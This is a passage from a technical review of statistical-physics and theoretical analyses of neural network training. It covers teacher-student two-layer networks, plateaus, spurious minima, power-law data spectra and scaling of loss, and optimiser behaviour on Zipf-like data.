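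A linear student has no hidden units, so physicists used two-layer networks and one-pass training to study how hidden units divide up a task. In the classic analysis, David Saad and Sara Solla (1995) derived equations for students with any fixed number of hidden units. In *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks* (2019), Goldt, Advani and colleagues proved that these equations are correct for a large class of networks and extended them to students larger than their teachers.

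The teacher has M hidden units with weight vectors w*₁, …, w*_M, and the student has K units with weight vectors w₁, …, w_K. In the basic version all output weights equal 1 and only the first layer trains. For an input x with d entries, student unit k receives the number u_k = w_k·x/√d and teacher unit m receives v_m = w*_m·x/√d. Each unit applies a function g, and each network adds up the results. Three tables of numbers, called overlaps, describe how the weight vectors lie relative to one another:

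- student-student, Q_jk = w_j·w_k/d
- student-teacher, R_km = w_k·w*_m/d
- teacher-teacher, T_mn = w*_m·w*_n/d

The overlaps are enough to compute the error on new inputs. Both networks' outputs depend on x only through the numbers u_k and v_m. Because x is Gaussian, these numbers are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, and their covariances are the entries of Q, R and T. The error is therefore an average over a few Gaussian variables, even when the networks have thousands of weights.

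They are also enough to predict how training proceeds. Write Δ for the student's output minus the label. One training example changes w_k by −(η/√d) g′(u_k) Δ x. Taking the product with w*_m and dividing by d gives the change in the overlap:

R_km changes by −(η/d) g′(u_k) Δ v_m.

A single example thus moves the overlap by an amount of order 1/d, and it takes about d examples to move it appreciably. Over that many independent examples the random part averages out, leaving a smooth path. If α is the number of examples divided by d, then

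dR_km/dα = −η⟨g′(u_k) Δ v_m⟩,

dQ_jk/dα = −η⟨g′(u_j) Δ u_k⟩ − η⟨g′(u_k) Δ u_j⟩ + η²⟨g′(u_j) g′(u_k) Δ²⟩,

where the angle brackets are averages over x and any label noise. Every average on the right depends only on Q, R, T and the noise level, so the equations are closed: knowing the overlaps now determines the overlaps later. For 784 inputs and four hidden units in each network, 26 changing numbers replace 3,136 weights.

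The last term, with η², comes from the randomness of individual examples, so it is absent from gradient descent on the population loss. Label noise increases the error through this term.

Goldt and colleagues proved that the gap between the equations and a real training run shrinks as 1/√d, provided that g is bounded and smooth. Sigmoidal units, which level off at both ends, satisfy this condition, but ReLU does not. *Phase diagram of Stochastic Gradient Descent in high-dimensional two-layer neural networks* (Veiga, Stephan and colleagues, 2022) extends the proof to other combinations of width and learning rate. The proof still does not cover ReLU, because the equations lose the regularity it needs when two units line up perfectly, and successful training makes units line up. In simulations, the equations nevertheless describe ReLU networks well.

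### The plateau and specialisation

Goldt and colleagues trained a four-unit sigmoidal student on labels from a four-unit teacher with 784 inputs. The error fell quickly, stayed nearly constant for a long time, then dropped sharply. During the plateau, every student unit had roughly the same overlap with every teacher unit, so the student had learned what the teacher's units have in common but not how they differ.

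The plateau lasts because two units with identical weights receive identical gradients and can never separate. In practice random initialisation leaves small differences between units, of order 1/√d in the overlaps, and these grow exponentially. For most of the plateau they are too small to affect the error. Once they are large enough, each student unit turns towards a different teacher unit, which physicists call specialisation, and the error collapses. (A power-law spectrum in the inputs changes the plateau.)

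Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues (2026), in *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks*, worked out the escape explicitly for units that square their input, g(z) = z². Their plateau is a little different, in that the student units have almost no overlap with the teacher at all. The lengths of the student's weight vectors settle first, to a value that depends only on the number of units. After that each overlap with the teacher grows exponentially and independently of the others. If the starting overlaps have variance ε², which is about 1/d for random weights, the average fraction of the loss removed by time t is

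4ε²(e^(16t/M) − 1) / (1 + 2/M − K/(K + 2)).

The student's width K appears only in the denominator, while the teacher's width M sets the rate in the exponent. With a three-unit teacher and 10,000-dimensional inputs, widening the student from 3 units to 30 cuts the time the loss takes to fall by a tenth by only about 7%. This assumes a learning rate proportional to K, the scaling that gave the fastest escape in the paper's numerical search. Extra units help mainly by raising the chance that one of them starts with a better alignment. The Hessian is consistent with this, since it shows that the plateau is a saddle with many flat directions and that extra student units hardly change the proportion of directions that lead downhill.

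A student with squared units can compute the same function with many different weights. Its output depends on the weight matrix W only through WᵀW, so rotating the hidden units among themselves changes nothing, and even a student the same size as its teacher has a continuous surface of perfect solutions. With three units in each network, the surface has three dimensions. Bocchi and colleagues proved that training ends at the perfect solution closest to the starting weights. Someone who expected each student unit to specialise in one teacher unit might wrongly conclude that the student had failed to learn.

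### What extra hidden units do to the final error

Without label noise, the students that Goldt and colleagues analysed eventually reach zero error whether or not they have units to spare. With noise of variance σ² in the labels, one-pass training at a fixed learning rate never settles, and the student keeps a residual error. For sigmoidal units with only the first layer training, the residual at small η is about

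(ησ²/2π)(K − M + M/√3).

Each of the M student units matched to a teacher unit contributes 1/√3 to the bracket, and each surplus unit, which has no teacher unit to match and so fits only noise, contributes 1. Doubling the student's width from four to eight units with a four-unit teacher therefore multiplies the residual error by 2.7. Linear and ReLU students showed the same growth with width. Weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights, never helped the oversized students. Replacing the Gaussian inputs with MNIST digits left the curve unchanged, which is evidence that the result does not depend on the inputs being noise.

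Training the output weights too reverses the result for sigmoidal units. Several student units copy the same teacher unit, and their output weights share its contribution. The student in effect averages several noisy estimates, and for a one-unit teacher the residual error falls as 1/K. For ReLU and linear students, the error does not change with width. Goldt and colleagues found that better solutions exist for linear students and that gradient descent would stay at one if it started there, but it does not find them from small random weights.

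So the question "do extra units hurt?" has no general answer even in this small model, and part of the reason is that width is tangled up with the learning rate. Veiga and colleagues separated the two. They divided the student's output by its width, let the learning rate scale as d^(−δ) and the width as d^κ, and found that only the sum κ + δ matters for the regime:

| κ + δ | What happens as d grows |
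|---|---|
| Above 0 | The residual error vanishes, using about d^(1+κ+δ) examples |
| 0 | A residual error remains, proportional to the learning rate and the noise |
| Between −½ and 0 | Random fluctuations dominate and the student never aligns with the teacher |
| Below −½ | The proof no longer guarantees deterministic equations |

Saad and Solla's analysis, which uses a fixed width and learning rate, belongs in the second row. The first row requires more data. With 1,000 inputs, raising κ + δ from 0 to ½ multiplies the number of examples by about 32. In this set-up, a wider student does better for much the same reason that a smaller learning rate does.

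### Bad local minima

Unlike a saddle, which delays training, a local minimum can end it. In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2017), Safran and Shamir showed that a ReLU student can get stuck at a positive loss even when it is the same size as the teacher. Their proof was partly computer-assisted. These are minima of the population loss, so more data cannot remove them.

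Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, used the overlaps to describe these minima. They trained only the first layer and used a teacher whose weight vectors were perpendicular and equal in length. From 10,000 random starts, the final losses clustered at a few separate values. Each value corresponds to a number of student units that point away from the teacher units they should match. The remaining units shift to compensate for the error, which cancels the gradient that would otherwise turn the misaligned units around.

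The table gives the share of runs that ended in a bad local minimum, as reported in *Mean-Field Analysis of Loss Landscapes in Overparameterized Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Huang, 2026).

| Teacher units, M | Student of the same size | Student with one extra unit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 13.2% | 0.07% |
| 10 | 33.3% | 1.9% |
| 15 | 78.0% | 18.1% |
| 19 | 92.5% | 51.5% |

One extra student unit makes a large difference, but a smaller one as the teacher grows. Safran and others proved in 2021 that slightly widening the student turns some of these minima into saddles. Huang and colleagues found that widening removes the family of minima with a single stray unit, but families with two or more can remain. With two extra units and a 17-unit teacher, bad minima became rare. The extra units seem to help only if their weight vectors can shrink. When Huang fixed the length of every student weight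 vector, a student with two more units than its teacher still ended at several distinct positive losses.

With 17 units in each network, the main clusters of these minima had losses between 0.0125 and 0.0543, compared with about 2.9 for the best constant prediction. A student stuck in one of them therefore still explains between 98% and 99.6% of the variance in the labels. Its test error would look good on a typical plot even though it has not recovered the teacher's weights.

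### Learning and overfitting at different times

One-pass training cannot overfit, because the student never sees an example twice. Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, studied a student trained repeatedly on a fixed set of n noisy examples. The labels are y = φ(u·x) + noise, where u is a single direction in the input, so the teacher amounts to one hidden unit. The student averages the outputs of m hidden units, each multiplied by an output weight a. The main case has three training examples for every ten first-layer weights, few enough for the student to fit the noise perfectly.

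If the initial size of a does not depend on m, training separates into stages. The student's units first turn towards u, in a time that does not depend on m. Training and test error fall together, and when the student's nonlinearity suits the target, both approach the lowest level that the noise allows. The test error then changes little for a long time. At times of order m, the training error falls to zero and the test error rises. The units turn away from u again, which Montanari and Urbani call feature unlearning, and the student ends up no better than a model with fixed features.

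The delay comes from the output weights. A 1996 theorem by Peter Bartlett implies that a network of this kind can fit noise only if its output weights are large, of order √m. After the first stage they grow at a rate of order 1/m, so little changes until a time of order m. When the labels are pure noise, as in the random dataset, the same student first learns to output zero and starts to memorise only after a time of order m. The student therefore learns a teacher's rule well before it fits the noise added to the labels, which is a reason to stop training early.

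Montanari and Urbani conclude that larger networks start to overfit later if the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of weights. The result also depends on the starting weights. If the weights a start at order √m, the student quickly learns roughly the best linear approximation to the target, then fits the noise without ever learning u.

The theory replaces the student's errors with Gaussian random functions that have the same mean and covariance. Its predictions closely matched simulations of real two-layer networks, but the rigorous result is only that, with ordinary starting weights, overfitting cannot begin before a time of order m^(1/4).

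### How hard is a random teacher?

Martinelli and colleagues remark that teachers with random weights make easy tasks, because random vectors in many dimensions are almost perpendicular. In 3,072 dimensions the typical correlation between two of them is 0.018, so the teacher's units barely interfere with one another. They also built harder teachers, whose units cut the input space along parallel planes to give checkerboard-like functions. With four units and four inputs, none of 20 same-size students reached zero loss, whereas nearly 99% of Huang's students matched a ReLU teacher with six perpendicular units. This contrast is only suggestive because the activation functions differ. Within their own family of teachers, however, Martinelli and colleagues found that difficulty rose with the number of hidden units per input dimension. A random teacher with a few dozen units and thousands of inputs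 is at the easy end of that scale.

There is a second reason to expect an easy task, and it takes only a short calculation. Let z be a standard Gaussian number. ReLU(z) has a mean square of ½ and a mean of 1/√(2π), so its variance is

½ − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.341.

The best linear approximation to ReLU(z) has slope ½, so its variance is 0.25, or about 73% of ReLU(z)'s total variance of 0.341. The linear part is the first-degree term of the Hermite expansion, which splits a function of a Gaussian variable into uncorrelated polynomials of increasing degree. The quadratic term adds a variance of 1/(4π), or another 23% of the total, and all the higher terms together contribute about 3%.

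The same shares hold for a layer of ReLU units with random output weights of mean zero, because the cross terms between units cancel on average. A student can therefore fit almost three quarters of the variance in a random ReLU teacher's labels with a linear function, so a steep early fall in the loss on such a dataset is poor evidence that the student has learned any nonlinear features.

The remaining quarter can be out of reach for a different reason. A general quadratic function of 3,072 inputs has about 4.7 million coefficients, and 5,000 examples cannot determine them. For a student trained on that many examples from a very wide teacher, the nonlinear part of the labels behaves much like noise. If it were exactly independent noise, a least-squares linear fit would have a test error of

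0.27 × (1 + 1.59) ≈ 0.69

of the teacher's variance, where 1.59 is the same penalty for fitting noise that a linear student paid on the random dataset. The task has an exact solution in principle, yet at this sample size a linear student would predict new labels only modestly better than a constant.

### Choices that change the task

The kind of learning problem depends on the teacher's width. A teacher with a few units depends on only a few directions in the input, and a student gains a great deal by finding them. A very wide random teacher depends on so many directions that there is little for a student to find beyond the linear part of the teacher's function.

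The make-up of a random ReLU teacher also depends on its depth. When the network is very wide and has no bias terms, and its inputs are high-dimensional, applying the same kind of Gaussian average once per hidden layer gives the make-up of a deeper teacher.

| Hidden layers in the teacher | Share of the mean squared output that is constant | Share of the variance that is linear |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 73% |
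| 2 | 49% | 60% |
| 3 | 60% | 51% |

A deeper teacher is less linear, but its output also varies less across inputs. With three hidden layers, a student that predicts only the average label already has 60% less mean squared error than one that always predicts zero. Two studies that both report "a random ReLU teacher" may be setting quite different tasks. Subtracting the mean label and comparing the student with the best linear fit would reveal the difference, which a raw loss curve does not show.

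If the teacher's labels have no noise, the student's error can in principle reach zero, so any remaining error points to a plateau, a bad minimum or too little data. When the labels are noisy, the final error depends on the learning rate, the width and which layers are trained, and training for longer on a fixed dataset can make the error rise again.

The lowest error a student can reach depends on how well its architecture matches the teacher's. A student with the same architecture can fit the labels perfectly, but training may not find that solution, and adding one or two units often helps. A mismatched student may have no perfect solution. In the extreme case, a linear student learning from a one-hidden-layer ReLU teacher can never reduce its error below 27% of the variance of the labels. A ReLU student with fewer units than a teacher of perpendicular units also keeps some error, even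 with unlimited data. Real images are closer to the mismatched case, since there is no reason to think that a small ReLU network produced their labels.

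## Rescaling singular values to a power law

Gaussian inputs also lack the steep singular value spectrum of photographs, however they are labeled. The power-law dataset gives noise a similarly steep spectrum and leaves everything else random.

### The recipe

Kalra and colleagues decompose the input and target matrices of a random dataset separately. They multiply the kth singular value of the inputs by A_x k^(−B_x) and the kth singular value of the targets by A_y k^(−B_y), then recombine the factors into X and Y.

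A_x sets the overall size of the inputs, and B_x sets how quickly their singular values fall, so the covariance eigenvalues fall roughly as k^(−2B_x). A_y and B_y do the same for the targets. With ten outputs, as in CIFAR-10, B_y = 1 makes the tenth singular value of Y about a tenth of the first. With a single output, Y has one row and therefore one singular value. B_y then has no effect, since 1^(−B_y) = 1, and A_y rescales the targets.

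For 5,000 inputs of 3,072 numbers each, the singular values of the noise run from about 126 down to 15, a ratio of about 8. With A_x = B_x = 1, the largest stays at 126 because k = 1 there, and the smallest is divided by 3,072, which reduces it to about 0.005. The ratio between them becomes about 25,000, and the ratio between the eigenvalues is over 600 million. An exact 1/k law would give a ratio of 3,072 between the singular values. The extra factor of 8 comes from the spread the noise already had, so on log-log axes the spectrum bends below a straight line at its lower end.

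The rescaling also reduces the total variance of the inputs from 3,072 to about 5, and A_x would have to be about 24 to restore it. Kalra and colleagues kept A_x = A_y = 1 and trained a two-layer linear network with every combination of exponents 0 and 1 to find out which combinations produce the dense sharpness bands seen with real images. Their runs with B_x = 1 therefore have smaller inputs as well as a steeper spectrum. Changing the learning rate compensates for a change in A_x in a one-layer linear network that starts at zero, but generally not in a two-layer network, where the size of the inputs relative to the starting weights also matters.

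The rescaling changes only how training reaches the best linear fit, which still removes about 61% of the variance of a random target.

### Other ways to choose a spectrum

Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, use nearly the same method but divide out the data's original spread. They multiply the data along each eigenvector by the square root of the ratio of the desired eigenvalue to the existing one, so the sample has exactly the desired spectrum. They also give the targets their own power law by choosing how strongly the labels should vary along each direction and solving for the linear teacher that produces such labels. The inputs and targets are therefore related, unlike those in the power-law dataset of Kalra and colleagues.

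Both recipes rescale a sample after it is drawn, so each rescaled input depends on all the others. Researchers can make new test inputs by applying the same rescaling matrix to fresh noise, but these inputs will have a different spectrum. With B_x = 1, their largest variance is 1, compared with about 3.2 in the training sample, and their smallest variance is about 20 times that of the training sample.

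Most theoretical work instead draws each input independently from a Gaussian distribution with a chosen covariance Σ. This supplies the unlimited examples that one-pass training needs, and the power law holds exactly for the distribution and approximately for any sample. Σ can also be built from another matrix rather than from a formula in k. *The Underlying Scaling Laws and Universal Statistical Structure of Complex Datasets* (2023) takes its variances from the singular values of a matrix in which the correlation between features i and j varies as a power of their distance |i − j|.

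The exponent can be set to match spectra measured on real images. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) reports that the spectra of several image collections had about ten large eigenvalues, then a long stretch falling as i^(−1−α) with α no more than ½, and finally a tail of small eigenvalues. In *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*, Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026) fitted an exponent of 1.29 to the first 100 eigenvalues of CIFAR-10, and 1.35 to the 11th through 200th. An exponent of 1.3 corresponds to B_x of about 0.65 in the recipe above, and makes the hundredth eigenvalue about one four-hundredth of the first. Setting B_x = 1 gives a much steeper spectrum, in which the hundredth eigenvalue is about a ten-thousandth of the first.

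Another option is to copy the whole covariance matrix of an image set. Paquette and colleagues passed CIFAR-10 images and Gaussian inputs with the same covariance through a layer of random weights, then compared the output spectra. With ReLU units, the two spectra agreed to within a few percent. With units that cube their input, the spectrum for images was up to 30% higher, because cubing makes the output covariance depend on more than the input covariance. The Gaussian inputs are therefore a good substitute for the images when studying the spectrum after one ReLU layer, but the comparison did not involve training.

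### From a power-law spectrum to a power-law loss

Consider a one-layer linear network trained by gradient descent. Along the ith eigenvector of the input covariance, each step multiplies the error by 1 − ηλᵢ. If that direction contributes Lᵢ to the initial loss, the loss after t steps is

L(t) = Σᵢ Lᵢ (1 − ηλᵢ)^(2t),

plus whatever no linear fit can remove. Now suppose that the eigenvalues fall as λᵢ = λ₁ i^(−a) and that the shares of the initial loss fall as Lᵢ ∝ i^(−b), with b > 1.

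When ηλᵢ is small, (1 − ηλᵢ)^(2t) is close to e^(−2ηλᵢt). This stays near 1 until t reaches about 1/(2ηλᵢ) and then drops quickly towards 0. At any moment, then, the network has learned the directions up to about

m(t) = (2ηλ₁t)^(1/a)

and has hardly begun on the rest. The remaining loss is the sum of the untouched shares,

Σ_{i>m} i^(−b) ≈ m^(1−b)/(b − 1),

and substituting m(t) gives

L(t) ∝ t^(−(b−1)/a).

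Each direction still converges exponentially. The power law arises because, as training proceeds, most of the remaining loss comes from slower and slower directions. The condition b > 1 keeps the sum finite however many directions there are.

With a = b = 2, the loss falls as t^(−1/2), so halving it requires quadrupling the number of steps. At ηλ₁ = ½, about 5.4% of the initial loss remains after 100 steps, 2.7% after 400 and 1.3% after 1,600. With a flat spectrum and the same learning rate, each step reduces the loss to a quarter of its previous value, so less than a millionth of the initial loss remains after ten steps.

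The power law ends when the network reaches the last direction. After that, a single direction dominates and the loss falls exponentially. *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning* (2022) proves that the time to fit all N directions grows as N^a, which is on the order of 9 million steps for 3,072 directions and a = 2.

### The part played by the targets

The exponent b describes how the initial loss is divided among the directions, which depends on the targets as well as the inputs. For example, if a linear teacher has weight w*ᵢ along direction i, that direction contributes ½λᵢ(w*ᵢ)² to the initial loss of a student that starts at zero. Random teacher weights have similar sizes in all directions, so b = a and the loss falls as t^(−(a−1)/a). If the weights instead fall as i^(−c), then b = a + 2c and the loss falls faster, as t^(−(a+2c−1)/a). With a = 2, increasing c from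 0 to 1 raises the decay exponent from ½ to 3/2.

Pure-noise targets have no power law. In a sample, an independent Gaussian target has the same expected component along each of the 3,072 directions, so b = 0. The removable 61% of the loss is spread evenly over these directions, and gradient descent removes it only as fast as m(t) grows. In a one-layer linear network with A_x = B_x = 1 and half the largest stable learning rate, gradient descent removes only about 4% of the initial loss in 10,000 steps, compared with all 61% if B_x = 0. If a random linear teacher had labelled the same power-law inputs, less than 1% of the initial loss would be left. The input spectrum is the same for the random and teacher targets, so a flat-looking loss curve on the power-law dataset mostly reflects its random targets.

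Researchers can measure a and b for a given problem and check the formula. In an example from *Tight Convergence Rate Bounds for Optimization Under Power Law Spectral Conditions* (2022), the kth eigenvalue fell roughly as k^(−1.37), and the loss contained in directions beyond the kth fell as k^(−0.34). This makes b − 1 equal to 0.34, so the predicted loss exponent is 0.34/1.37, or about 0.25. The loss followed such a power law until very late in training. At that rate, halving the loss takes about 16 times as many steps.

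The same reasoning applies to wide nonlinear networks whose weights barely move, except that the λᵢ are now eigenvalues of the operator that governs how the network's outputs change, rather than of the input covariance. *Universal scaling laws in the gradient descent training of neural networks* (2021) treats such networks on smoothly distributed inputs and finds exponents that depend on the input dimension d and on how smooth the activation function and the target are. When a wide, randomly initialised ReLU network generates the targets, the loss exponent is 3/(d + 1), which is ½ for d = 5 and ¼ for d = 11. The loss can therefore follow a power law even when no one has built one into the data.

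For the error on new inputs, the number of training examples sets a further limit. *Disordered Dynamics in High Dimensions* (2026) works this out for power-law features, where a is called the capacity exponent and b − 1 the source exponent. After long training on P examples, the share of the error left along direction k is about

1/(1 + (P/k)^a).

With 5,000 examples and a = 2, this fraction is 0.04% for the hundredth direction and 50% for the five-thousandth. Directions far beyond the Pth stay essentially unlearned however long training lasts, so the error on new inputs stops following the power law earlier than the training loss does.

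### Two-layer students

*Analyzing Neural Scaling Laws in Two-Layer Networks with Power-Law Data Spectra* (Worschech and Rosenow, 2024) extended the overlap equations for teachers and students to inputs with power-law spectra. Worschech and Rosenow used one-pass training, sigmoidal hidden units and fixed output weights. The inputs were Gaussian, and their covariance matrix had L distinct eigenvalues, with the l-th proportional to l^(−(1+β)), so a = 1 + β in the notation here.

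When the inputs have a flat spectrum, the current overlaps between weight vectors are enough to determine how those overlaps change. With a general covariance Σ, the change in an overlap J·B depends on J·ΣB, whose change depends on J·Σ²B, and so on. If Σ has L distinct eigenvalues, this chain stops after L terms, because Σ satisfies a polynomial equation of degree L and Σᴸ is therefore a linear combination of lower powers. For four units in each network and ten distinct eigenvalues, the system has 320 equations.

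For a linear student and a random teacher, the error falls as t^(−β/(1+β)), which is the formula above with b = a. Worschech and Rosenow also froze all but the first n input weights at their starting values. The error then levelled off at a value proportional to n^(−β), as expected if the remaining loss comes from the directions not yet learned. They repeated this test with real inputs from a large set of CIFAR-10-style images, for which β is about 0.3. The simulations matched the prediction calculated from the measured spectrum. The labels still came from a linear teacher, so the test supports the treatment of the inputs but gives no evidence about real labels.

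Nonlinear students must first leave the plateau on which all their units look alike. More distinct eigenvalues shorten this plateau. For large M and L, the escape time scales as M²/(ηL), where M is the number of hidden units in each network. In simulations, the plateau could disappear. This is partly because Worschech and Rosenow hold the total variance fixed, so the leading eigenvalue grows with L, which strengthens the student's signal along that direction. The plateau's height and length also vary between random teachers, even with very many inputs, which does not happen when the spectrum is flat.

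After the plateau, the order reverses and the power-law student learns more slowly. Close to the teacher's weights, the equations are nearly linear, and each direction's error shrinks at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue. Summed over directions, the error decays as t^(−β/(1+β)), as it does for a linear student, whereas on flat inputs it decays exponentially. Simulations with 40 hidden units and 512 inputs agreed with this exponent. The derivation assumes a small learning rate and a student with the same number of units as its teacher.

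### Fast escape and slow convergence

A single squared unit shows the same trade-off in more detail. In phase retrieval, a problem from imaging, the labels are y = (w*·x)² and the student has to find w* up to its sign. *Fast Escape, Slow Convergence* (Braun, Loureiro and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem for Gaussian inputs whose covariance eigenvalues are proportional to i^(−a), with a > 1 and total variance 1. The paper studies gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero, on the population loss.

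The loss depends on only two numbers, u = wᵀΣw* and s = wᵀΣw, and training has three phases:

1. The student starts with u of order 1/√d, where d is the number of inputs. This overlap grows exponentially and reaches a fixed size after a time of order log d.
2. Both u and s approach their final value of 1. Getting within ε of it takes a time of at most order ε^(−2a/(a−1)) log(1/ε).
3. The student slowly learns the directions in which the inputs barely vary.

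By the end of the second phase the loss is small, but the average squared error in the weights has hardly changed. A weight error eᵢ adds about λᵢeᵢ² to the loss and eᵢ² to the squared weight error, so thousands of wrong weights in low-variance directions barely raise the loss. For a = 2 and 10,000 inputs, Braun and colleagues' formula for the third phase implies a time of about 33,000 to remove a tenth of the weight error, while log d is about 9. Steeper spectra make the loss fall faster but the weight error fall more slowly. Studies that use such data to test whether a student recovers its teacher have to measure the weights, because the loss on new examples can be low while many weights are still wrong.

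The speed of the escape depends on what researchers hold fixed. With total variance 1 and a = 2, the leading eigenvalue is about 0.61 for any large d, whereas every eigenvalue of a flat spectrum is 1/d. The equations of Braun and colleagues give an early growth rate of 12λ for the flat spectrum and between 4λ₁ and 12λ₁ for the power law. When d is 10,000, the power-law student therefore escapes thousands of times sooner, but only because its leading eigenvalue is thousands of times larger. In full-batch training, a larger leading eigenvalue also raises the sharpness and lowers the largest stable learning rate by a similar factor, so most of the advantage disappears when escape time is measured in steps at that learning rate. In one-pass training, the total variance of the inputs also limits the learning rate, so comparing the spectra at fixed total variance is fairer there.

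*A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (2026) gives a related result for information that the covariance does not contain. For a randomly initialized student with N inputs, the part of the loss that depends on the signal is of order N^(−k/2), where k is the information exponent. A flat spectrum gives k = 4, but k drops to 2 when the signal is tied to a direction whose variance grows with N, as it does for the leading directions of a power-law spectrum. With 3,072 inputs, this raises the initial signal from about 10^(−7) to about 3 × 10^(−4). A power-law spectrum can therefore help a student begin to learn features that are not visible in the spectrum.

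### Spectra inside the network

In a deeper network, only the first layer receives the inputs directly. Paquette and colleagues proved that, for Gaussian inputs with a > 1 and polynomial activation functions, the output of a layer of random weights follows a power law with the same exponent as its input, apart from a logarithmic correction. For realistic sizes the correction is noticeable, and a random ReLU or tanh layer reduced the fitted exponent by up to 0.26.

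Training also changes the exponent. In their experiments, the fitted exponent was 1.35 for the CIFAR-10 inputs. In the last layer after training, it was 1.40 for a ResNet-20, 1.46 for a convolutional network and 1.53 for a fully connected one. *Learning reshapes power-law anisotropy in internal representations* (Nakamuta and Teramae, 2026) solves the training dynamics of a wide two-layer linear network with power-law inputs and a power-law teacher. The exponent of the hidden layer's spectrum stays the same if the weights barely move, but otherwise it changes during training, and the change can reverse direction. Choosing B_x therefore fixes the exponent of the first layer's inputs, but later layers may train on inputs whose spectrum keeps changing.

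### Superposition and an exponent of 1

In all the formulas so far, the loss exponent depends on the data, but *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a student for which it does not. A network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions by giving the features overlapping directions.

The inputs have 1,024 features, each of which is usually zero. Feature i is active with probability proportional to i^(−a), and an active feature takes a random value between 0 and 1. The teacher multiplies feature i by i^(−c). Without superposition, the student is a linear map from 1,024 features to 1,024 outputs, and its loss should fall with training time t as t^(−(a+2c−1)/a). The experiments matched this prediction closely.

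To create superposition, a fixed random matrix W compresses the features into K < 1,024 dimensions. The student applies a trainable K × K matrix to the compressed features, expands the result with Wᵀ, adds a trainable bias and applies a ReLU. In the middle of training, the loss fell as a power of the number of steps, with an exponent near 1 for every a, c and K tested. Without superposition, the exponent for a = 1.1 and c = 0 is 0.09, so halving the loss takes about 2,000 times as many steps. An exponent of 1 requires only twice as many. With superposition, making W trainable left the exponent between 0.99 and 1.08.

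Chen and colleagues attribute this to the mixing of features. At time 1,000, the linear student had learned only about 400 of the 1,024 features and had hardly started on the others. In the compressed student, the losses on all features fell together. They support this explanation with a calculation in which W spreads every feature evenly over the K dimensions, so the student learns them all at the same rate.

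This calculation does not explain the exponent, because if everything learned at one rate, the loss would fall exponentially, as it does with a flat spectrum. The calculation also replaces the compressed covariance WΣWᵀ with its average over all possible W, which is flat. But for any particular W, the projected covariance keeps the power law of the original, according to a result that Paquette and colleagues cite for random linear projections. The losses on individual features could still fall together, since each feature is spread over both fast and slow directions.

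The bias and the ReLU are probably essential. Chen and colleagues say that the exponent of 1 appears only with them, but do not explain where it comes from. Their main comparison adds the bottleneck, the bias and the ReLU together, so it does not isolate the effect of the bottleneck. The result also holds for only part of training, because the compressed student cannot represent the teacher exactly and its loss eventually levels off, at a value that falls with K as roughly K^(−1.3). The linear student also has an exponent of 1 when the feature frequencies fall exponentially instead of as a power law, so the exponent alone is not evidence of superposition.

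### Where the results agree

In the table, a is always the exponent of the input eigenvalues. A random teacher has weights of similar size in all directions.

| Student and teacher | What falls, and how | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Linear student, random linear teacher | Loss, as t^(−(a−1)/a) | Holds until the last direction is reached |
| Two-layer sigmoidal student, random teacher (Worschech and Rosenow) | Error on new inputs, as t^(−(a−1)/a) after the plateau | Equal widths, only the first layer trains, small learning rate |
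| One squared unit, random teacher (Braun and colleagues) | Weight error, by a share proportional to t^(1/a)/d | Gradient flow on the population loss |
| Linear student, teacher weights falling as i^(−c) (Chen and colleagues) | Loss, as t^(−(a+2c−1)/a) | Sparse inputs, no bottleneck |
| Compressed student with bias and ReLU (Chen and colleagues) | Loss, roughly as t^(−1) | Sparse inputs, middle of training only |

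The first four rows share a mechanism. Late in training, each direction converges at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue, and by time t the student has learned about t^(1/a) directions. The rows differ in how much error each unlearned direction adds. In the squared-unit model, each adds the same weight error, so learning t^(1/a) directions removes a proportional share of that error. Applying the derivation to that model's prediction error gives t^(−(a−1)/a), as in the first two rows. For the exponent of about 1.3 measured on CIFAR-10, this is t^(−0.23). As a approaches 1, the value for Zipf-distributed words, the loss exponent approaches zero.

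The compressed student is the exception, but another paper also reports an exponent that does not depend on the spectrum. *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling* (2026) trains students to sort inputs into a teacher's 128 classes, with the best learning rate chosen for each amount of data. Under stochastic gradient descent, the loss fell as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.33 for flat inputs, 0.35 for a = 1 and 0.34 for a = 2, measured over the largest tenfold range of data. Over the whole range, a = 2 gave 0.41. The inputs had only 32 dimensions, so the time needed to learn the last direction, which grows as 32^a, is short even for a = 2. The slow learning that remained probably came from the classification task. To show the effect of a power-law spectrum on a loss curve, an experiment needs enough input directions that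 some are still unlearned throughout training.

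## Comparing optimisers on power-law data

Researchers usually train language models with Adam, which beats plain gradient descent by a wider margin on text than on images. One possible cause is the uneven frequency of words. Under Zipf's law, the kth most common word has a frequency proportional to 1/k. If a vocabulary of 32,000 words followed this law exactly, about 130 words would make up half of all text. But text differs from images in many other ways, so comparing the two cannot isolate the cause. With synthetic data, researchers can make the frequencies proportional to 1/k^α and vary α alone.

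For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient g and another, v, of its square. Apart from small corrections, its update is

w ← w − η m/√v.

If Adam's averages included only the latest gradient, m/√v would be g/|g|, which is 1 or −1. Sign descent uses this update, w ← w − η sign(g), so every weight moves the same distance however small its gradient. Theorists often study sign descent in place of Adam.

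### Rare words and rare classes

Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, traced much of the gap between the two optimisers to rare words. They trained the language model GPT2-Small and sorted the tokens by frequency into groups that each covered about a tenth of the data. Stochastic gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest tokens, while Adam made progress on every group. Each rare token adds little to the average loss, but together they account for much of it. By contrast, if the data had only two classes in a ratio of 99 to 1, slow learning of the rare class would affect just 1% of the data.

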